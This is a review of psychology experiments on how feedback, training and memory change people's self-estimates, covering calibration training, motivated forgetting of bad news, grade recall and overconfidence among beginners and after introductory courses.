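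Sixty-one online participants decided which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After a first session without feedback, they completed eight training sessions of 270 decisions each. They received points every 27 decisions. One group earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the control group for the difficulty level they reached. After training, participants repeated the first session, again without feedback.

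Calibration improved in the group with calibration feedback and got slightly worse in the control group. The gain was similar on images that participants had not trained with and on a memory task that involved recognising words or shapes. This looks like much better transfer than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had found. But the training raised confidence on average, starting in the first session, rather than lowering participants' inflated opinions of themselves. Resolution, adjusted for task performance, also improved, although the evidence was too weak to show whether this improvement carried over to the memory task.

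Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues offer another explanation for the gain in *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022). In the first session, participants knew only that 1 meant "very low confidence", which in a choice between two images naturally means a guess. In the training sessions, the scoring treated 1 as a 0% chance of being right, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and 4 as 100%. Only the group with calibration feedback learned this. The score for each decision was 1 minus the Brier score (the squared error of the probability). Someone who is guessing therefore scores 0.5 on average by choosing 1, but 0.72 by choosing 2 or 3. Participants who had been using 1 for guesses could improve their scores by moving up the scale, without knowing themselves any better. They could do the same on the memory task, so the apparent transfer might only mean that they remembered how the scale worked. The training sessions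 also introduced payment for good confidence ratings, and rewards can raise confidence by themselves.

The timing supports this explanation. Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that confidence had already jumped between the last five decisions of the first session and the first five of the second. From the first training session onwards, adjusted resolution improved no more with calibration feedback than in the control group. Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In their simulations, adjusted resolution fell when people simply became more confident. But Rouy and colleagues reply that a change in how people use the scale could still raise adjusted resolution, for example because two ratings are easier to apply consistently than four.

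They then repeated the training, keeping the rewards and the meaning of the scale the same in every session, and found moderate evidence that it had no effect on adjusted resolution. The final analysis included only 18 people and compared them with the control group from the original experiment, so it does not strongly refute the earlier finding. But it removes much of the reason for thinking that eight sessions improved people's general ability to judge themselves.

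### Competing repeatedly against the same person

Confidence training usually concerns a person's own answers. *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* (Rose and Windschitl, 2008) tested whether people also learn how they compare with someone else. Pairs competed at trivia, and before each round they estimated their chances of winning on each topic. Every topic had one winner and one loser, so unbiased estimates would average 50%, but participants expected to win on easy topics and lose on hard ones. They thought their opponents knew about as much as they did, but gave this little weight in their estimates.

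In the first of four experiments, the topics changed every round. Participants who learned both players' scores were hardly less biased in the third round than in the first. Participants had learned similarly little from Moore and Healy's changing quizzes. In the fourth experiment, 54 people played six rounds on the same two topics, fast food chains and 1950s films. They then estimated their chances against the same opponent on ten new topics.

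| Estimated chance of winning | Round 1 | Round 6 | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy topics | 59% | 55% | 67% |
| Hard topics | 34% | 46% | 30% |

The gap between participants' estimates of their chances on easy and hard topics shrank from about 25 points to 9 over the six rounds, then rose to 37 on the new topics, about as large as in people with no practice. No comparison group estimated its chances on the new topics without playing first, so the study could have missed a small benefit. But participants had clearly not learned a general lesson such as "my opponent finds easy questions easy too". Rose and Windschitl think participants had mainly become surer of what their opponent knew about two topics.

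Most of the improvement also came from participants becoming less pessimistic about the hard topic, while their excess optimism about the easy one fell only from 9 points to 5. In the third experiment, which also had six rounds, optimism about the easy topic did not fall at all. People may be more receptive to good news, but their estimates had also been further from 50% on the hard topics, so they had more to correct.

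### Feedback about one's own memory

In 2026, two teams tested whether feedback makes people better judges of their own memory. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf, 2026) reports four experiments in which people studied three lists of 40 words. Participants predicted their chance of recalling each word, which is called a judgement of learning (JOL), and then wrote down all the words they could remember.

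People make some consistent mistakes in this task. They expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size makes little or no difference. They also barely raise their predictions for words they know they will see twice, although a second look helps a great deal.

In the first experiment, some participants saw which words they had recalled, and others also saw their own prediction beside each word. A third group saw how earlier participants had done and read an explanation of two mistakes people make in their predictions, one about print size and the other about a second look at a word. None of these kinds of feedback corrected either mistake more than giving no feedback. The second experiment combined all three and also failed to do so. In the third and fourth, the researchers added a description of how the mistakes arise, for instance that large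 words feel easier to learn. This partly corrected the mistake about second looks in the third experiment but not in the fourth. In three of the four experiments, the effect of print size on predictions shrank over time, with or without feedback.

Overestimation gave way to underestimation in both experiments, as predictions fell and recall improved. In the first experiment, participants' predictions were on average 5.1 points too high on the first list, 3.1 points too low on the second and 2.7 points too low on the third. In the second experiment, they went from 9.3 points too high to about 3 points too low. This also happened in the groups without feedback, presumably because trying to recall the words showed participants how hard it was.

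Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, studied people who mostly underestimated themselves. Participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember where to take five special ones. In the first experiment, with 164 people, half only practised five times. The others also predicted their score before each practice round, and afterwards learned their actual score and whether their prediction had been too high or too low. Everyone then estimated how well they would do in the main task. These estimates were on average 17.9 points too low in the practice-only group and 11.1 points too low in the feedback group. By the end of the main task, both groups were underconfident by about 6 points, but the feedback group still had smaller absolute errors (11.4 points compared with 16.2).

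The second experiment, with 416 people, added the parts of the training one at a time. These are the errors in participants' estimates just before the main task:

| Training | Average signed bias | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | −5.5 | 25.4 |
| Practice and predictions | −13.1 | 28.2 |
| The same, plus actual scores | −9.5 | 17.5 |
| The same, plus "you overestimated" or "you underestimated" | −11.6 | 19.4 |

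This time feedback made individual estimates considerably more accurate but did not reduce average underconfidence, which was already small in the practice-only group. Underconfident people tended to raise their estimates and overconfident people to lower them, so the changes cancelled out in the average. Making predictions without seeing results did not help at this stage. When people had both predictions and results, telling them the direction of their error added nothing, presumably because they could already see it.

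That comparison requires the original estimate. At the end of the second experiment, Ngai and Gilbert asked participants to recall the estimate they had given before the main task. On average, people in all four groups remembered it as 5 to 9 points closer to their actual performance than it had been. Someone who receives only a result may therefore underestimate how wrong they were, which a written prediction prevents.

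### How long the training lasts

Most of these experiments ended within hours or a few weeks at most, and participants usually made their last estimates soon after the last feedback. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, however, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of their 24 trained participants three months to a year later. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions about cities and historical dates.

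| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Answers given 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group was still much more careful about claiming certainty and was better calibrated than either other group. The eight researchers had overcorrected and were all underconfident.

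The last row shows how much people's confidence changed between easy and hard questions, relative to how much their accuracy changed. Trained people adjusted no better than untrained people. They had apparently learned to give lower probabilities on all questions, like the students with calibration feedback in Stone and Opel's experiment, which works well at one level of difficulty. The trained group got 67% right both in its last training session and on this test, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that it may only have been lucky in the test's difficulty. On an easier test it would probably have been clearly underconfident.

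The comparison has other weaknesses. The untrained people came from a state employment office, and only the other two groups were told to be as well calibrated as possible. Trained participants might have remembered what to do when asked, without being less overconfident in daily life.

Participants also had little reason to resist the feedback. Few people's self-respect depends on knowing whether Helsinki is larger than Milan or seeing which of two shapes is brighter. The motives that Bénabou and Tirole describe for forgetting bad news should therefore be weak in these experiments. Those motives should be stronger when the feedback concerns an ability such as intelligence, which researchers have used to test whether people still accept unwelcome feedback weeks later.

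## Experiments that track self-estimates from minutes to a month after feedback

People may discount unwelcome feedback as soon as they hear it, or they may accept it at first but fail to retain it. A single-session experiment can detect only the immediate discounting.

### Good and bad news in the first few minutes

A rational person does not always react equally to good and bad news. In an example adapted from *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior* (Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, 2021), a student is sure that she is in the top half of a group of ten and thinks each of the top five places equally likely. On a scale where 10 is the best place, her average estimate is 8. She then learns whether she did better than one randomly chosen person from the group. By Bayes's rule, good news should raise her estimate to 8.3 and bad news should lower it to 7, because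 she already expected good news and so learns less from it. Overconfident people should therefore react more strongly to bad news, and if they react equally to both, they are partly resisting the bad news.

Some early experiments found resistance of this kind. Eil and Rao asked people to estimate their rank on an intelligence test and in physical attractiveness, before and after giving them good or bad news about their rank. Grossman and Owens report in *An Unlucky Feeling* (2011) that these people responded much less to the bad news. Möbius and colleagues found the same bias, and found that people changed their beliefs too little after either kind of news. Later results have been mixed. Coffman and colleagues list four papers that found greater adjustment to good news and seven that did not.

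*Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution* reports that people's tendency to update optimistically depends on whether they expect to learn the truth. Wishful thinking is probably less attractive to someone who will see their real rank in half an hour. Many experimenters did not control what participants expected, which may be one reason for the disagreement.

Grossman and Owens studied people's estimates of their scores rather than their ranks. Participants took a quiz of ten logic puzzles and stated their beliefs about their score before the quiz, after it and again after feedback. They knew the feedback was their true score plus a random whole number from −2 to 2. Other participants followed the same procedure but estimated the score of a randomly chosen participant instead of their own.

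| Average overestimation (questions out of ten) | Before the quiz | After the quiz | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 1.40 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Someone else's score | 0.47 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

The feedback removed about 40% of the overestimation that remained after the quiz. Participants believed, on average, that the random number had lowered their feedback by 0.65, although the number averaged about zero. People who estimated someone else's score did not think that person had been unlucky.

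Participants who blamed bad luck were mostly being reasonable, given what they already believed. Suppose someone thinks she got either 6 or 7 right, with equal probability, and her feedback is 5. Her true score could be anything from 3 to 7, and each score had the same chance of producing a 5. The feedback therefore gives her no reason to change her mind, and she should conclude that the random number was negative. In 78 of 90 cases, Grossman and Owens could compare participants' beliefs with Bayes's rule. These participants thought their feedback was 0.39 too low on average, while the rule implied 0.43. Their mistake was in what they believed before the feedback, rather than in how they used it.

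In the other 12 cases, the feedback ruled out every score that the participant had thought possible. All 12 had overestimated themselves. On average, they scored 3.3, estimated 6.4 before the feedback and received feedback of 2.4. A true score could be at most 2 above the feedback, so theirs could average no more than 4.4, but their estimates after the feedback still averaged 4.8. A few low scorers therefore did resist the evidence, although they reduced their overestimates by about half.

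Participants then took a second quiz of the same kind. Before it, they overestimated their score by 1.18 on average, compared with about 1.6 before the first. But their average score also rose, from 4.7 to 5.2. Adding the overestimates to the scores gives an average prediction of about 6.3 before the first quiz and 6.4 before the second. So participants did not lower their predictions on average, even though they had accepted that they did worse on the first quiz than they had thought. People who estimated others' scores no longer overestimated them on the second quiz.

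Grossman and Owens suggest that people use feedback to revise their beliefs about a performance, but not necessarily about the ability behind it. One noisy score is fairly weak evidence of ability, so a small change in people's beliefs about it would have been reasonable. But if people kept treating every bad result as evidence only about that test, they could still overestimate their ability after many results.

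### Several honest results after an inflated one

In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015), 71 participants received several results in a row. They took four general knowledge tests of ten questions each and earned 25 cents per correct answer. About half of them found the answers to Test 1 printed at the bottom of the page. They were allowed to check their answers but instructed to do their own work. Many evidently copied, since 44% of this group reported a perfect score and nobody in the other group did.

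After each test, participants marked their own answers. They then looked over the next test, which had no answer key, and predicted their score.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key on Test 1: prediction | | 6.28 | 5.72 | 5.53 |
| Answer key on Test 1: score | 7.89 | 4.94 | 5.06 | 5.11 |
| No answer key: prediction | | 5.46 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
| No answer key: score | 4.51 | 5.00 | 4.77 | 4.86 |

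People who had been able to cheat overestimated their next score by 1.34 questions, then by 0.66 and then by 0.42. The last overestimate was not statistically significant, so Chance and colleagues conclude that the self-deception disappeared only after two disappointing results. But with only 36 people in the group, a real overestimate of that size could easily have failed to reach significance.

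The correction was also faster than the article's title suggests. Before Test 3, these participants had an inflated score of 7.9 and an honest one of 4.9. If they had weighted the two equally, they would have predicted 6.4. Their average prediction of 5.7 implies that they gave the honest score nearly three times as much weight as the inflated one, though they should have given the inflated one none.

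In a second experiment, with 148 people, one group had the answers to both Test 1 and Test 3. On Test 4, which had no answer key, this group predicted an average score of 5.75 and scored 5.28. Chance and colleagues interpret this as self-deception reviving after a new opportunity to cheat. But the overestimate of 0.47 is almost the same as the 0.42 on Test 4 in the first experiment, where nobody had a second opportunity. It was statistically significant in the second experiment partly because the group was larger, with 80 people instead of 36. Subtracting the errors of the groups without answer keys makes the case for a revival somewhat stronger, leaving overestimates of 0.56 in the second experiment and 0.25 in the first. Even so, self-deception that never fully went away could explain the results about as well.

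Another reason for caution is that two of the self-deception article's four authors, Gino and Ariely, also co-wrote a 2012 paper about honesty that *PNAS* retracted in 2021 because one of its experiments relied on fabricated data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an internal investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct. Both Gino and Ariely deny fabricating data. Neither case concerned the self-deception experiments, and as of June 2025 its journal's copy of the article carried no correction or retraction notice. Still, it would be unwise to rely on these results unless an independent team repeats them.

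### Beliefs a month after feedback

All of these changes took place within little more than an hour. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tested whether feedback still affects beliefs a month later. His participants solved ten reasoning puzzles like those in intelligence tests. He divided them into groups of ten and asked each person how likely they were to be in the top half of their group. Each person then learned whether they had done better or worse than each of three randomly chosen members of the group. Zimmermann counted the feedback as good news if the person had beaten at least two of the three, and as bad news otherwise.

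Three comparisons are quite strong evidence. Someone who thinks all ten places are equally likely should put their chance of being in the top half at 50%. They should lower it to 26% after losing two of the three comparisons, and to about 2% after losing all three.

Zimmermann studied 339 participants, including a group that received no feedback. He asked some of the others for their new beliefs on the same day as the feedback and the rest a month later. Among those asked on the same day, bad news lowered their stated chance of being in the top half by about 14 percentage points, to 46%. Among those asked a month later, it lowered the stated chance by only about 4 points, to 54%. Good news raised it by about 11 points, to 79%, in both groups.

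This is the clearest experimental evidence that self-estimates drift back after feedback, and the pattern is what the theory of selective memory predicts. The influence of bad news faded by about 11 points more than that of good news, though the size of this difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 19 points). The result holds when Zimmermann compares people with the same test score or the same rank, so it does not just reflect differences in ability between those who received good and bad news.

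Time alone did not raise people's self-estimates. Among those who received no feedback, the average self-estimate changed by 0.2 points over the month. A third of them raised their estimates, almost as many lowered them, and the rest did not change them.

Zimmermann compared different people at the two times, so those in the later group had not already committed themselves to an answer after the feedback. But the data therefore don't show how individuals changed. Most people may have moved partway back to their original estimates, or some may have forgotten the bad news entirely while others remembered all of it.

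Even people who answered right after the feedback changed their estimates by an average of only 11.8 points, when the change implied by Bayes's rule was about 20. They followed the rule somewhat more closely after good news than after bad, but the difference was not statistically significant. Waiting 15 minutes made no detectable difference, so estimates must take longer than that to drift back.

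Half of each group is in the top half, so people's stated chances of being there should average 50%. Zimmermann's figures imply that they averaged about 64% before the feedback and 62% straight after it. Among those he questioned a month later, the average rose from about 63% before the feedback to 66%. The feedback hardly reduced overplacement even at first, because good news raised some estimates, which were already too high, almost as much as bad news lowered others. A month later, people as a group were slightly more overconfident than if they had received no feedback.

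### Forgetting bad news, or avoiding it

Zimmermann asked another 118 people to recall their feedback after a month. He paid them for a correct answer and let them answer "I don't recall". About 91% of those with good news remembered it correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad news. Of the people who had won all three comparisons, 96% were right and 4% said they didn't recall. Of those who had lost all three, 36% were right and 38% said they didn't recall.

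Choosing "I don't recall" made no financial sense, since a guess cost nothing and might have earned money. Zimmermann gave 45 other people an ordinary memory task with the same options, asking them to pick out a number they had seen on a list. Of the 20 who didn't give the right answer, only one chose "I don't recall". The people who had received bad news may therefore have been avoiding an unpleasant thought rather than reporting a gap in their memory. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number task involved a delay of about a minute, and people may be more willing to guess after a minute than after a month.

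Some people also remembered their results as better than they were. Those who received bad news recalled an average of 0.27 more wins than they actually had, even when Zimmermann counted each "I don't recall" answer as no error.

Participants may have remembered good news better simply because most of them expected it. If that were the whole explanation, people who put their chance of being in the top half below 50% should have remembered bad news better. The recall test included 38 such people, of whom 85% remembered good news correctly and only 60% remembered bad news. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that self-protective memory would produce.

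Zimmermann then told some participants that they would have to assess themselves again a month later. This table shows changes in the stated chance of being in the top half, for people who won or lost all three comparisons:

| | Same day | A month later, no warning | A month later, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won all three | +15.5 | +16.0 | +14.2 |
| Lost all three | −20.8 | −4.9 | −20.1 |

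The warning seems to have prevented the drift back almost completely. Only 52 people in the last two columns lost all three comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain. How the warning worked is also unclear. People may have repeated the bad news to themselves or written it down, or they may have seen less point in consoling themselves if they would soon be asked again.

He also offered some participants a much larger payment for remembering their feedback correctly, and concludes that incentives for accuracy reduce motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true. If people can remember more when offered money a month later, at least some of the bad news was still in their memory, and they had not been making the effort to retrieve it.

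These results all concern feedback that people received only once. An employee who gets a bad review every month has less time to forget each one before the next, and several bad reviews are harder to explain away than one. Zimmermann's experiment did not test whether the effect of a second or third round of bad news would also fade.

### A larger experiment with a one-week delay

Coffman and colleagues got quite different results. In April 2020, 1,816 undergraduates at Arizona State University took a 12-question maths quiz and a 12-question verbal quiz online. Most overestimated their scores, especially in maths, where men guessed 7.7 and scored 6.5, while women guessed 6.4 and scored 5.7.

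About 82% of the students then learned, for each quiz, whether they had done better than one randomly chosen student. Half of this group stated their beliefs again immediately, and everyone did so a week later. Coffman and colleagues could therefore follow the same people from just after the feedback to a week later, which Zimmermann could not do. Students who answered immediately held much the same beliefs after a week as those who did not, so answering early did not seem to keep their beliefs from changing.

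The researchers combined students' estimates of their scores and ranks into one measure. The changes below are in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between students.

| Change since before the feedback | Immediately | A week later | A week later, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.11 |
| Bad news | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
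| No feedback | | +0.12 | |

Here the effect of good news faded more than the effect of bad news, which shrank only from 0.21 to 0.17. Students without feedback became more confident over the week, for no obvious reason. If the other students would have done the same without feedback, bad news had a considerably larger lasting effect than good news.

After a week, students correctly recalled 88% of their feedback, and they were about 9 percentage points more likely to remember bad news than good. Most of this difference came from students who had received good news about one quiz and bad news about the other, and who may have mixed the two up. When Coffman and colleagues looked only at feedback that students remembered correctly, its effects on their beliefs faded in much the same way, so people can remember a result and still give it less weight over time.

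After bad news, men's self-estimates immediately fell by 0.28 standard deviations, then partly recovered to 0.20 below the starting level a week later. Women's fell by 0.17 and stayed there. But men's reactions to good news faded by about as much as their reactions to bad news, which one would not expect if they were protecting a high opinion of themselves.

In the published 2024 version of their paper, Coffman and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning does not explain their results well. Their sample was much larger than Zimmermann's. Dropout does not seem to explain why the two studies' results differ, since students were about equally likely to return after good and bad news.

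The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results. A week may be too short for people to forget bad news. Losing to one random student also hurts less than losing to two or three people on an intelligence test, so students may have had less reason to forget it. Coffman's students also knew that they would take similar quizzes a week later and had already chosen how they wanted to be paid for them. Coffman and colleagues suggest that accurate beliefs were useful to their participants, which may have discouraged wishful thinking. This would fit Zimmermann's finding that the effect of bad news lasted when people expected another assessment. But nobody varied the delay, the type of test and the expected use of the feedback within one experiment, so these explanations are guesses.

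None of the other studies covered here directly repeats Zimmermann's experiment, so for now the claim that a lowered self-estimate rises again within a month rests mostly on that one experiment. Coffman and colleagues mention a related experiment by Chew and others, who questioned people months after an intelligence test and found that they had flattering beliefs about how they had done on specific questions. This supports the idea that memories become rosier, but not the more specific claim about self-estimates.

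### How schoolchildren remember their grades

*Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2024) provides evidence from outside the laboratory, using the Beginning School Study, a survey that followed 790 children in Baltimore's public schools from 1982. Interviewers asked pupils to recall the maths grade on their last report card, and the researchers could check the answers against school records. The possible grades were Excellent, Good, Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory.

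The timing of the interviews made them close to a natural experiment on forgetting. Pupils had received their report card a month or two before the spring interviews, but four or five months before the autumn ones, ahead of the summer holidays. Among pupils with one of the two middle grades, who could misremember it as either better or worse, 76% recalled it correctly in spring and 48% in autumn. In nearly all the additional errors, pupils remembered a better grade than they had received.

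The survey also covers several years in which pupils kept receiving report cards. In the table, 4 means Excellent and 1 means Unsatisfactory.

| Interview | Recalled correctly | Average recalled grade | Average actual grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1987 | 50% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Spring 1988 | 74% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Autumn 1988 | 48% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Spring 1989 | 67% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Autumn 1989 | 51% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
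| Spring 1990 | 72% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Autumn 1990 | 48% | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Pupils remembered their grades as about 0.3 higher than they were every spring and 0.5 or 0.6 higher every autumn. Fresh report cards made their memories more accurate, but the improvement did not build up from year to year. Recall was no more accurate in autumn 1990 than in autumn 1987, after three more years of grades. The number of pupils interviewed ranged from 172 to 496 in these years, so the small differences between years mean little.

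Interviewers also asked pupils what grade they expected next. The same pupil was about 8 percentage points more likely to expect too high a grade when they remembered a past grade as higher than it was than when they did not, compared with a usual rate of 28%. Because this compares pupils with themselves, it can't be explained by some children being generally both forgetful and overconfident. But a pupil who felt especially hopeful one term might both remember a better grade and expect one, so the false memory need not have caused the prediction.

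False memories can't be the only reason for the overconfidence, either. Of the pupils who received an Unsatisfactory, 36% later remembered it correctly, but only 9% of those about to receive one expected it. Many pupils evidently knew their last grade was bad and hoped the next would be better, much as Grossman and Owens's participants did with their second quiz.

Pupils received nothing for answering correctly, so some may have told the interviewer a better grade than they remembered. Roy-Chowdhury replies that dishonesty would not explain why the errors grew with time. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since lying about a grade from before the summer is easier than lying about a recent one. Ordinary forgetting could also produce flattering errors. A pupil who has forgotten her grade but thinks she is good at maths will probably guess too high. In that case, overconfidence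 would cause the memory error rather than result from it. Roy-Chowdhury's own model allows each to influence the other, as in the theory of fragile self-esteem.

He also used the model to simulate correcting pupils' memories of their grades. In the simulation, pupils' opinions of their own ability fell, and so did their later grades, at least over the few years the data cover. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and no one actually reminded the pupils of their grades. Still, they suggest that reminding a weak pupil of bad results might do harm unless the pupil also gets help to improve.

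## Experiments that teach the skill itself

Teaching people a skill might also correct their self-estimates. If people overrate themselves because they can't see their mistakes, as Kruger and Dunning believe, then anyone who learns to do a task properly should see the mistakes in their earlier work and rate it lower, even if nobody tells them their score.

Kruger and Dunning expect this only in fields such as grammar and logic, where doing the task and judging it take much the same knowledge. A bad golfer, by contrast, can see where the ball went. They also expect people to overestimate themselves only when they know enough to come up with answers that seem right. Most people, for example, realise that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs.

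### Ten minutes of logic training

Kruger and Dunning gave 140 Cornell students ten versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Each problem showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. Here the answer is A and 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 7 could break it, though the 7 is a tempting choice.

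The students then estimated how many problems they had solved and how they compared with their classmates. A random half spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterwards, without being told their scores, everyone went back through their own test, marked each answer as right or wrong, and estimated their results again.

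The lowest-scoring quarter consisted of 37 students, who had solved an average of 0.3 problems and ranked at the 13th percentile.

| Lowest quarter's self-estimates | Trained (19 students) | Untrained (18 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 5.3 → 1.0 | 5.8 → 6.3 |
| Percentile on the test | 51 → 32 | 55, no significant change |
| Percentile in logical ability | 55 → 44 | 55, no significant change |

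After training, these students' estimated scores no longer differed significantly from their actual scores. The untrained students became slightly more overconfident when they reviewed their answers. Training also helped the best students, who had solved every problem but placed themselves at the 78th percentile. After learning from the packet that their method was right, they raised their estimate to the 87th.

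The trained students in the lowest quarter still ranked themselves too high, perhaps because the packet contained no information about how their classmates had done. It is less clear whether they still overrated their logical ability, since they had just improved at this kind of problem.

Regression to the mean can explain some of the overestimation before training. Across all 140 students, estimated and actual scores correlated at only .50, so the lowest scorers were likely to look overconfident. But regression can't explain why the trained students' estimates fell after training. Their test scores stayed the same, and the untrained students, who had done just as badly, did not lower their estimates.

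The experiment is good evidence that people need some knowledge of a task to recognise their mistakes. It is weaker evidence that low performers have unusually poor insight, because the packet worked much like an answer key, and anyone can mark a test accurately with one. The problems also all had the same structure, so a student with one wrong idea could get nearly all of them wrong and then discover every mistake at once. Someone who learned one grammar rule would presumably find far fewer of the mistakes in an essay.

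Kruger and Dunning also report that training worked by improving students' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In the lowest quarter, trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, and untrained students marked 3.5. But nearly all of these answers were wrong, so a student who thought six were right must have marked about six inaccurately. For this group, the marking score is almost the same measurement as the overestimate, so it adds little evidence about how the training worked.

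### Beginners who get feedback on every case

Kruger and Dunning asked students to reassess a test they had already taken, but people learning a skill usually have to judge their current ability. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, found that a little learning can make those judgements worse. In four of their six studies, participants learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from patients' symptoms, and received feedback after every case. The symptoms were only a rough guide to the disease, so even a skilled diagnostician would sometimes have been wrong.

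In *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, the former poker player Annie Duke relays figures that Sanchez and Dunning gave in a magazine article. The last two rows of this table come from Sanchez and Dunning's summary of the studies.

| Stage of learning | Actual accuracy | Self-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First cases | 55% | 50% |
| After a little experience | Under 60% | 73% |
| Later | Improves slowly | Levels off |
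| Later still | | Begins to rise again |

The participants started out slightly underconfident, but within a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, a pattern Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble".

Luck does not explain the average self-estimate of 73%. Someone who is right 55% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting at least four of the first five cases right, and might reasonably feel encouraged. But other people start badly, so good and bad luck should roughly cancel out across participants. If everyone had started from an estimate of 50% and adjusted it sensibly as results came in, the average would have stayed between 50% and 60%. People were therefore basing their estimates on something other than their results.

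Sanchez and Dunning trace the bubble to theories that participants formed after just a few cases. Participants thought they had worked out how to read the symptoms, but their theories were full of errors. Their confidence levelled off as they questioned and refined these theories in light of later cases.

Feedback may have been slow to expose the errors because the symptoms were unreliable. A participant with a wrong theory could treat a failed diagnosis as an unusual patient. Kruger and Dunning similarly argue that people can easily blame failure in general on something other than their ability, because success usually requires ability, effort and perhaps some luck, and lacking any one of these is enough to fail.

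Confidence levelled off only temporarily in these studies, and researchers who stopped at that point could easily have concluded that feedback had solved the problem. HotAir's *Skeptics say do your own research. It's not that simple* (2022), an extract from an essay that Dunning co-wrote, ends its description of the experiment there, with confidence more in line with proficiency.

The other two studies compared self-ratings of financial literacy across age groups. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older people and rose again in late adulthood, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily with age. The pattern resembles the one in the laboratory, but comparing age groups doesn't show how individuals changed, and older and younger people may have had different educations and experiences with money.

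### How easily confidence rises

Beginners can become more confident if they meet easy tasks before hard ones. Cate and colleagues (2026) told people that many kanji, the characters used in Japanese writing, look like what they mean. Participants then guessed the meanings of a series of characters, starting with either the easiest or the hardest. Those who started with the easiest thought they had done better overall than those who started with the hardest. They were also more confident about future tasks that involved reading kanji, such as understanding a recipe. Both groups saw characters of the same range of difficulty, so early successes seem to have affected people's self-assessments more than later failures did.

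People's confidence can rise even when they have learned almost nothing useful. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (2022) reports that people who watched a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves without dying. They had no chance to try, so they got no feedback to correct that confidence.

In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) varied how much people knew before they diagnosed real diseases. In their first experiment, 86 undergraduates saw patients' symptoms in three stages, chose one of four diseases at each stage, and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. One group had no extra information, one studied a list of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and one could consult the list throughout. The brief study period left people more confident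 and less accurate (The Learning Scientists, *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*).

Hong and colleagues took the idea of revealing a case in stages from an older study by Oskamp, who gave clinicians more and more information about a single patient. The clinicians became much more confident at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. Beginners are therefore not the only people who can become more confident than their learning justifies.

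### What introductory courses do to claims of knowledge

Students may overestimate their knowledge even after a real course, which offers much more instruction than a five-minute list. Atir and Dunning (2025) tested this in *Learning More Than You Can Know* with made-up terms, so anyone who claimed to know what one meant was overclaiming.

Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2024), also by Atir and Dunning, describes how they mixed three financial terms they had invented, such as "annualized credit", with real ones. 91% of respondents claimed some knowledge of at least one invented term, and 60% claimed some knowledge of all three. The people who considered themselves experts claimed the most.

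After an introductory finance class, students claimed to know more about invented finance terms than students in a comparison class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about these terms, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. Atir and Dunning found the same in a class on psychology and law, and overclaiming was still elevated two years later.

Students choose their classes, so those who took finance might have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. Two further experiments avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to introductory training on GPS or another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered, even after Atir and Dunning accounted for test performance.

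Atir and Dunning give two reasons why the training increased overclaiming. It made people feel more like experts, and it gave them a basic framework into which they could fit plausible but wrong interpretations of terms they had never seen. The second reason suggests that some overclaiming is a side effect of useful learning. Guessing from familiar words is often a good way to understand a real term, but a student who knows what "annualized" and "credit" mean can also guess at the made-up term "annualized credit", and may mistake that guess for knowledge.

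Overclaiming differs somewhat from overestimating a test score. A student could predict her finance exam result perfectly and still claim to recognise a financial product that doesn't exist. Exams usually cover what the course taught, so hers would be unlikely to correct this, and she could receive accurate grades for years without learning the limits of her knowledge.

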